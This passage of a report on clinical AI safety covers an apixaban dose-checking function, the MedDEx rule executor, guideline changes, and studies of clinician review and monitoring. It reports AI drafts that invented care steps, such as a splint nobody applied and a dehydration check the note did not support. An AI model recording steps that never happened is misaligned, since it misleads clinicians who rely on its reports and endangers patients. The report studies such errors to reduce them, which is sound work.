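        "age": None if age is None else age >= 80,
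        "weight": None if weight_kg is None else weight_kg <= 60,
        "creatinine": None if creatinine_mg_dl is None
                      else creatinine_mg_dl >= 1.5,
    }
    met = sum(value is True for value in criteria.values())
    missing = [name for name, value in criteria.items() if value is None]

    if met >= 2:
        return "2.5 mg twice daily"
    if met + len(missing) < 2:
        return "5 mg twice daily"
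    return "STOP: obtain " + " and ".join(missing)
```

In Python, `None` stands for a missing value. For the 82-year-old with no recorded weight, the function returns "STOP: obtain weight", and once a nurse enters her weight, it returns a dose.

Most of the code deals with missing values, which are easy to get wrong. If the database stored her missing weight as 0, as some do, the function would treat her as weighing less than 60 kg and return 2.5 mg, which is too little if she weighs 70 kg. If the code instead treated a missing weight as "not 60 kg or less", it would return 5 mg, the error in the original AI note, and neither version would produce a warning.

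The function can't detect that a weight is three years old, so it relies on the surrounding software to pass on an outdated weight as missing. Many laboratories outside the US also report creatinine in micromoles per litre, in which her normal result would be about 106. If that number were entered without conversion, the function would treat it as far above 1.5 and wrongly halve the dose of a patient who weighs 70 kg. Like the template, the code covers only the dose rule, and apixaban has different doses for other uses, such as treating an existing clot.

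The ordering software could run the function when the prescriber signs and reject a dose that does not match the function's output. If it ran the function again whenever a new weight or creatinine result arrived, it would also detect when a patient's correct dose had changed since the first prescription.

### MedDEx: a rule executor for whole guidelines

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to entire guidelines. Its system, MedDEx, divides the work into three stages:

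1. An LLM reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts, such as whether a tumour has spread.
2. A rule executor works out anything that follows from those facts, including the cancer's TNM stage, and follows the guideline's branches to a treatment scenario.
3. The LLM writes a plan using only the guidance for that scenario.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code for the rules. The researchers checked it against the guidelines and made no changes once testing began.

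The most informative tests used LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, each with the treating clinician's written plan. The rules sort patients into nine scenarios using a fixed sequence of questions. For a patient whose cancer has spread, the first question is whether the tumour has a mutation that a targeted drug can treat.

#### The same facts, with and without rules

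In one experiment, the LLM and the rule executor each had to choose the scenario, given the same patient facts and the correct stage. The researchers then tried to improve the LLM's choices with better prompts. The table shows how often each method chose the scenario in the clinician's plan.

| How the scenario was chosen | All cases | Cancer that had spread |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
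| With the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| With step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| With nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| With five attempts combined | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| With constrained decoding and no reasoning | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 86.8% |

The best LLM result was 20.4 points below the executor's. Nearly all of the gap came from cancers that had spread, where the order of the questions matters most. For cancers that had not spread, the executor reached 73.5% and the best LLM version 69.4%. With step-by-step reasoning, the LLM chose the right broad group of scenarios 94.2% of the time, as often as the executor, but often picked the wrong scenario within that group.

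The 12.0% result for constrained decoding came from a version that also removed the model's reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop the constraint caused.

The executor's 79.9% is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a simple program identified each clinician's scenario from the wording of the diagnosis and treatment and may have misread some plans. Some clinicians will have departed from the guideline for good reasons.

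#### Why the executor needs good inputs

When MedDEx had to work out the stage from the record instead of receiving it, the executor's agreement was 67.0%. The researchers then kept the executor unchanged and made its inputs worse. Agreement fell to 65.3% without the stage calculator, to 54.5% without a separate request to the LLM for staging evidence, and to 24.7% when the executor had to rely on a free-text description of the patient and a stage predicted by the LLM.

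A related experiment compared the finished treatment plans. Recording the patient's facts in structured form raised agreement with the clinicians' plans by an average of 9.0 F1 points, and having rules calculate the stage added 2.1. (The four published scores imply gains of 9.2 and 2.2.) The benchmark's "F1" is a score from an LLM judge. Rules chose the scenario in every version, so the second gain reflects only the use of rules for staging. Its small size suggests that a team with a working rule executor should work on the quality of the facts before moving more calculations into code.

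An older system, LCAgent, shows that rules don't always improve results. It also uses rules to choose the scenario, but from a free-text profile of the patient. Running on Qwen2.5-7B in English, it scored 45.1 on treatment plans when given the correct stage. The same model scored 52.9 with an ordinary prompt and no rules, and 65.5 as part of MedDEx. The apixaban function also depends on the accuracy of its input. If an LLM takes "68 kg" from a letter about another patient, the function will return 5 mg every time, and its consistency may make the answer look more reliable than it is.

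MedDEx can also reach the right scenario from a wrong stage. With Qwen2.5-7B, it got the exact TNM stage in only 26.9% of the English cases. Choosing a scenario requires only part of the stage, such as whether the cancer has spread, so many of the matching scenarios probably came from partly wrong stages. MedDEx was built to prevent this kind of process-output mismatch, but it at least makes the mismatch visible by recording the facts, the stage, the scenario and the plan separately. Its explanation of the stage also includes the rule that set it, which an LLM's own account of its reasoning may omit. An LLM judge scored these explanations 70.8 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the model's own explanations of the same stages.

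#### Other results and limits

On MEGA-CDP, the benchmark of invented cases described earlier, MedDEx with Qwen3-8B reached the reference conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the LLM. This test favors a rule executor, because the benchmark's cases and MedDEx's rules come from the same decision trees. On a third benchmark, MedGUIDE, MedDEx led by less than half a point. It made 2.0 model calls per case there, compared with 20.7 for a system in which several LLM "specialists" discuss each case.

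All the models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra helped write the rules but was never tested on choosing a scenario, and a model that capable would probably close some of the gap. The references for lung cancer came from clinicians' plans, and no independent panel judged which plan was best. The researchers also filled in default values for some missing facts and did not test a version that refuses to continue without them. MedDEx provides good evidence for separating reading a record from applying rules, but no evidence on how often a stop like the one for apixaban would prevent an error or delay treatment.

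### Where rules fit badly

Some guidance cannot become a rule. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a method that turns guideline recommendations into Python functions and discards any that do not name a concrete action or fit the form "if this condition holds, do this". "Discuss the risks of bleeding with the patient" names an action, but no program can judge whether the discussion was adequate. A hospital that automates only the recommendations that fit should keep a list of the rest, because staff may otherwise assume that a plan is complete once it passes every automatic check.

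Rules can also be too rigid for a patient they do cover. Staff could not weigh the woman with a broken hip, so the software would show "STOP: obtain weight" until she could stand. It needs the exception for a doctor's recorded estimate, but a narrow one. A patient estimated at 85 kg is safely above the 60 kg cutoff even if the estimate is 10 kg out, but one estimated at 62 kg could easily be below it. For estimates near 60 kg, the hospital could require a hoist with built-in scales or a second opinion. Frequent exceptions on one ward would suggest that it needs better equipment or that staff have learned to click past the rule.

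Patients with several illnesses are harder to handle, because most guidelines cover one condition at a time. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that following a single guideline closely is an imperfect measure of good care, especially for older patients. One of their cases is a man with knee arthritis who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Anti-inflammatory tablets are a common arthritis treatment, but with lisinopril they can harm the kidneys, so the reference plan prefers a gel. If the 82-year-old on apixaban also has arthritis, the tablets would raise her risk of bleeding. Two rule executors, one for each condition, could both work perfectly and still produce a dangerous combination, so a final check has to look at the whole list of drugs.

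Guidelines also change. In 2025, US guidance on mild high blood pressure lowered the cutoff for starting drug treatment from a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5%. It also replaced the calculator used to estimate that risk. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4% on the new calculator. He would have received only diet and exercise advice under the old rule, but now qualifies for a drug as well. Software with the old cutoff would wrongly omit the drug for every patient like him. Updating the cutoff but not the calculator would still misclassify some people.

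Outdated guidance also lowers LLMs' adherence to current guidance. Across 630 cases that tested recent changes, all seven Gemini models scored lower with the outdated article than with no article, while the updated article raised adherence by an average of 15.0 points. Articles for the wrong region had a similar effect. For example, US guidance recommends a statin for a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a low calculated risk, but UK guidance does not. The models were right to rely on the text they received, but this makes it important that somebody checks the text.

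Each set of rules and each stored excerpt therefore needs an owner, a region, a version number and a review date. When a guideline changes, the owner should rerun a fixed set of test cases, including patients just above and below every cutoff. If the log also records which version produced each plan, the hospital can find patients treated under the old 10% cutoff and ask their doctors to reassess them.

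## Clinician review and evidence from routine use

Rules and templates do not prevent every error, and most hospitals rely on a clinician to catch the rest before an AI system's output takes effect. How well this works depends largely on what the clinician can compare the output with.

### What a reviewer can see

| What the reviewer has | Errors they can find in the apixaban case | Errors they can still miss |
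|---|---|---|
| The note alone | The note lists age 82, weight 58 kg and a dose of 5 mg, which contradict one another | "Weight 70 kg", when nobody weighed her |
| The note and the patient's record | The record contains no weight, or only one from three years ago | The system chose the dose on Monday, and the weight arrived on Tuesday |
| The note, the record and the log | The dose came before the weight, or the prescription went out unsigned | A nurse guessed the weight and typed it in |
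| All of these, and a conversation with the patient and staff | The guessed weight, or black stools that nobody wrote down | Anything that people misremember |

A doctor who has just seen the patient already knows some of what is in the last row, and may notice at once that a note describes an examination that never took place. A pharmacist reading the same note would have no reason to doubt it. The doctor's advantage fades with time and is much smaller for a long hospital stay involving dozens of staff.

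### An invented splint

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested physician review of AI drafts using real past cases in a simulated record system at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patients without AI. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for the same patients from a small model that the researchers had trained for the task. Editing took a median of 32 seconds per note, compared with 69.5 seconds for writing without AI.

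One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. This is encouraging, but one error in one draft is little evidence of how often review catches invented steps. The physicians had also written about the same patient shortly before, so they knew the case better than a doctor who first reads a draft at the end of a shift.

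The researchers found omissions in six other cases. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written without AI for those patients, 21 lacked the same item. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not very important. It could also mean that physicians tend to omit the same things as the model, in which case reviewers would be least likely to catch what the draft leaves out. The researchers checked for the missing items in the unaided notes but not in the edited ones, so the study does not show whether review restored them.

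Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each one was written. For correctness, the unedited drafts scored 4.45 out of 5, the edited drafts 4.38 and the unaided notes 4.20. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the 32 seconds of editing made the drafts more concise but did not significantly change any other score.

### When the doctor writes first

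In Google's study, the nine primary care physicians wrote their own plans for the 200 cases. After submitting each plan, they read a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. Bergamaschi and colleagues report that adherence to the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The plan's grade improved in 51 cases and worsened in 6.

Physicians rarely made harmful edits. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases, dropped a required test in 3.5%, and dropped a required treatment, consultation or follow-up in 0.5%. In one case, the AI recommended starting levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test, and the physician rejected the advice.

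A doctor who writes a plan before reading the AI's can compare the two. If the AI's plan for the 82-year-old includes weighing her and the doctor's does not, the difference is easy to see. The comparison does not reveal a step missing from both plans, though, and 30% of the plans still fell short after revision.

Adherence rose most on specialist cases, doubling from 30.2% to 60.4%. Physicians left their plans unchanged in only 7.5% of these cases, compared with 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases. They therefore relied on the AI most where they were probably least able to check it.

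The gain may also be somewhat inflated. No group revised their plans without AI, so part of the improvement could have come from a second look. An LLM judge graded the plans against criteria that penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours anyone who copies items from a long list. The study also used written cases, so it could not show whether anyone would have carried out the added steps.

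### Telling the system what is wrong

A reviewer who finds an error can correct the note directly. If the system will go on making decisions about the patient, the reviewer also has to correct the system, and that correction can itself go wrong. Chen and colleagues, who audited the routes to correct diagnoses, tested this kind of correction on 150 cases in which a system had made its first error. They replayed each case with the same history up to the error and varied only the feedback. Clinicians then rated the system's next two decisions without knowing which feedback it had received.

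| Result | "Not accepted, reconsider" | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|
| The next decision no longer contained the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The error was gone, and the next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The specific correction included the problem, the right action and the reason for it. It worked about as well in ordinary prose (72.6%) as under fixed headings, so the feedback's content mattered much more than its format.

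In the apixaban case, if a clinician rejects "5 mg twice daily" without giving a reason, the system might try 2.5 mg, which is another guess. A specific correction would be, "She has no recorded weight. Ask a nurse to weigh her, and choose no dose until then."

Solving the original problem often did not make the case safe. After a specific correction, only 39.6% of cases had a resolved error, a defensible next decision and no new unsafe problem over both decisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that systems kept applying a correction after the evidence had changed. Suppose the reviewer wrote on Monday, "Give 5 mg if she weighs more than 60 kg." That was right while her creatinine was 1.2 mg/dL. On Tuesday she weighs 70 kg, but her creatinine has risen to 1.5. She now meets two criteria for the lower dose and needs 2.5 mg, but a system that follows Monday's correction would still give her 5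 mg.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21.0% of the new unsafe problems after a specific correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. This difference fits the explanation but does not account for most of the new problems. The extra risk from specific corrections is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points.

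Specific feedback is still clearly better. A "reject" button should prompt for a reason, and the reviewer should check the decisions that follow a correction as carefully as the decision that led to it. Rerunning the apixaban dose rule after each new result would also catch an outdated correction like Monday's.

### What clinicians change in practice

Studies of routine use show what clinicians do outside experiments. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final versions of 200 notes from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at the University of California, Irvine.

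Most of the 713 edits concerned clinical facts. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and an edit could fall into more than one group. In one, the draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. Clinicians also often clarified the timing or status of an order, which can help the next reader see whether a test is planned or complete.

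These results suggest that clinicians change the content of notes as well as the wording. They don't show what share of errors the clinicians caught, because the researchers selected only edited notes and did not compare the final versions with recordings of the visits. An edit can also add a detail the clinician prefers without correcting a mistake.

Stanford's pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries gives a better idea of how many errors reach the reviewer. The system drafted summaries for doctors to use in their own notes (Stanford University, 2026). The pilot involved 11 hospital doctors over 10 weeks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the doctors used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges.

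The drafts followed a format based on a best-practice template. Even so, in feedback on 100 of them, doctors identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. The doctors judged that most of the unedited drafts had no potential for harm.

These rates are for drafts, so they do not show how many errors remained in the summaries that the patients' next doctors received. They also depend on what the reviewers noticed. An omission that a doctor overlooked would be missing from the feedback and probably from the final summary. The pilot had no comparison group, so the doctors' lower burnout scores afterwards may have had other causes.

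### Advice that clinicians ignored or followed in Kenya

The most extensive evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe independently. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an LLM to review the clinician's notes and comment on them during the visit. The clinician decides what to do with the comments.

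*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an early version from 2024, which used GPT-4o and ran when a clinician pressed a button. Of 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final record. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

Reviewers rated 99% of the tool's 1,469 responses as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines. Only 14 responses fell outside that group, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful responses were in it. A hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed at least those 101. In another error, the tool reported no signs of dehydration although the clinician's note did not mention hydration, so the output described a check that nothing in the note showed had been done.

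The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by changing nothing, whereas good advice usually required a change of plan. One evaluator also contributed 10 of the 37 cases.

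Clinicians ignored the tool's good advice more often than they followed its bad advice. In 362 visits, they kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance. Some of its other suggestions did not suit the clinics, such as tests they could not do. In a separate study, the clinicians reported that responses like these made them trust the tool less.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version of the tool across about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model, so an independent trial was important.

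### Better notes without a measurable change in outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran in 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and expert reviewers rated 2,000 of the visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan.

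Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. Failure meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably reversed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and under 9% of the comparison group's.

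The result does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

Several individual steps in care are closer to the subject of pathways, and none of the differences below was statistically significant.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
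|---|---|---|
| Tested for diabetes, among adults classed as at risk | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |
| Started treatment, among adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 36 of 153 (23.5%) | 23 of 132 (17.4%) |
| Received a malaria drug after a negative test or no test, among those given one | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Referred to a nutritionist, among eligible young children | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) |

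The diabetes figures are large enough to be informative, unlike the malaria figures. The AI improved the notes but did not increase diabetes testing. Staff in both groups classed about half of the adults as at risk and tested only about one in twenty of those.

Copied text may explain part of the improvement. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* states in its methods that clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. A copied plan can make a note more complete even if nobody carries it out, and reviewers grading the note would give credit for it. The study did not measure how much of the improvement came from copying. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool improves its pathway should count completed tests and referrals as well as rate the notes.

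The trial also examined 1,000 "red" alerts, which the tool issued for critical concerns using a fixed output format and written severity rules. Experts judged 91.8% of them fully or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Well-formed and mostly sound warnings therefore often did not lead to the right action, which is an argument for blocking the most dangerous actions instead of only warning about them.

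### Estimating the errors that remain

A hospital can combine its figures for templates and review to estimate the number of residual errors. Suppose that without any safeguard, 100 of 1,000 cases would contain a missed step. A template prevents 60% of these, leaving 40. Review catches half of the 40, leaving 20. In general:

errors left = N × m × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

*N* is the number of cases, *m* the share with a missed step, *t* the share of those that the template prevents, and *r* the share of the remaining errors that review catches. In the example, 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 20.

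A hospital can easily measure *r* on the wrong errors. Suppose it tested its reviewers before introducing the template, and they caught 50 of 100 missed steps. They caught 42 of the 60 conspicuous errors, such as a blank where the weight should be, but only 8 of the 40 well-hidden ones, such as an invented weight. If the template prevents the 60 conspicuous errors, the reviewers will see only the hidden ones and catch 20% of them, not the 50% measured in the test.

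| Errors that review catches after the template | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Half of those that the template missed | 20 | 20 |
| One in five of those that the template missed | 8 | 32 |
| None, because review catches only what the template already prevents | 0 | 40 |

In the worst case, clinician review catches only errors that the template already catches, so it adds nothing, even though each safeguard looks useful when tested alone. A template is therefore best paired with a check for different errors, such as a comparison with ward scale readings.

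The formula also assumes that the safeguards create no errors. If the template leads to 10 false entries and review catches half, the hospital has to add 5 to the total. Reviewers may also read a tidy, complete form less carefully than a messy one, which would lower *r* further.

A hospital can properly measure *r*, the share of errors its reviewers find, by planting known errors in copies of old cases that have already passed through the template. The planted errors need to resemble the ones the system really makes, and the copies must stay out of live records. If reviewers found 20 of 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for *r* would run from about 35% to 65%. If 40 real errors then reached review, between 14 and 26 could remain afterwards.

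### Checking signed notes

The more direct method is to take a random sample of signed notes and compare them with the record, the log and the pathway's list of required steps. The sample has to be fairly large. If 2% of notes contain a missed step, an audit of 100 notes has a 13% chance of finding none (0.98¹⁰⁰). Even if an audit of 300 notes finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

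Comparing two auditors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors the audit misses. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 errors are found by both. If they work independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. But if both auditors tend to miss the same kind of error, such as a guessed weight, the true total is higher.

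Software can extend the audit to more notes. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method in which clinicians choose the key facts a summary must contain, and several LLMs vote on whether each fact is there. This method can detect omissions from the summary but would not detect an invented step.

LLM judges are less reliable on harm. Clinicians' reference ratings were lower for 71% of the decisions that the judge in Chen and colleagues' study rated as severely harmful. A hospital can use such a judge to decide which notes to examine first, but should correct the judge's rates with a sample of clinicians' ratings, as that study did.

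### From residual error to residual risk

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, treats risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so an error count alone does not measure risk. The standard requires manufacturers to evaluate residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they have put safety measures in place, and to keep collecting information once the device is in use. It does not set an acceptable level of risk.

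Suppose the 20 errors left in the example are all missing weights, and weight decides the dose for only 5 of those patients. If only one of the 5 weighs 60 kg or less, the 20 missed steps produce one wrong dose. Twenty missed bleeding checks could be far more dangerous, so a hospital should estimate the rate separately for each critical step rather than average across steps.

### Monitoring after launch

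An estimate from the first month can soon be out of date. In the safety study of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues note that companies often update their models and that performance can drift. They recommend continuous monitoring of the kind that regulators use for new drugs, but they doubt that developers and health providers will do this unless someone requires it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the version of AI Consult in the later trial fell outside its remit.

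Some warning signs are easy to collect but can be hard to interpret, such as how often clinicians edit a draft, how quickly they sign it and how often they override a stop. If the share of edited drafts falls from 60% to 30%, the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading them. Repeating the test with planted errors helps to distinguish these explanations, because clinicians who still read carefully should find about as many errors as before.

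The hospital should also decide in advance what audit result would make it act. If it audits 100 notes a month and the true error rate is 2%, it will find six or more errors in only about 1.5% of months, so six would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. For a step such as the bleeding check, one confirmed miss could be enough. The hospital might then return to the previous version of the template or model, look for other patients affected by the same fault, and have a second person check that step until the cause is clear.
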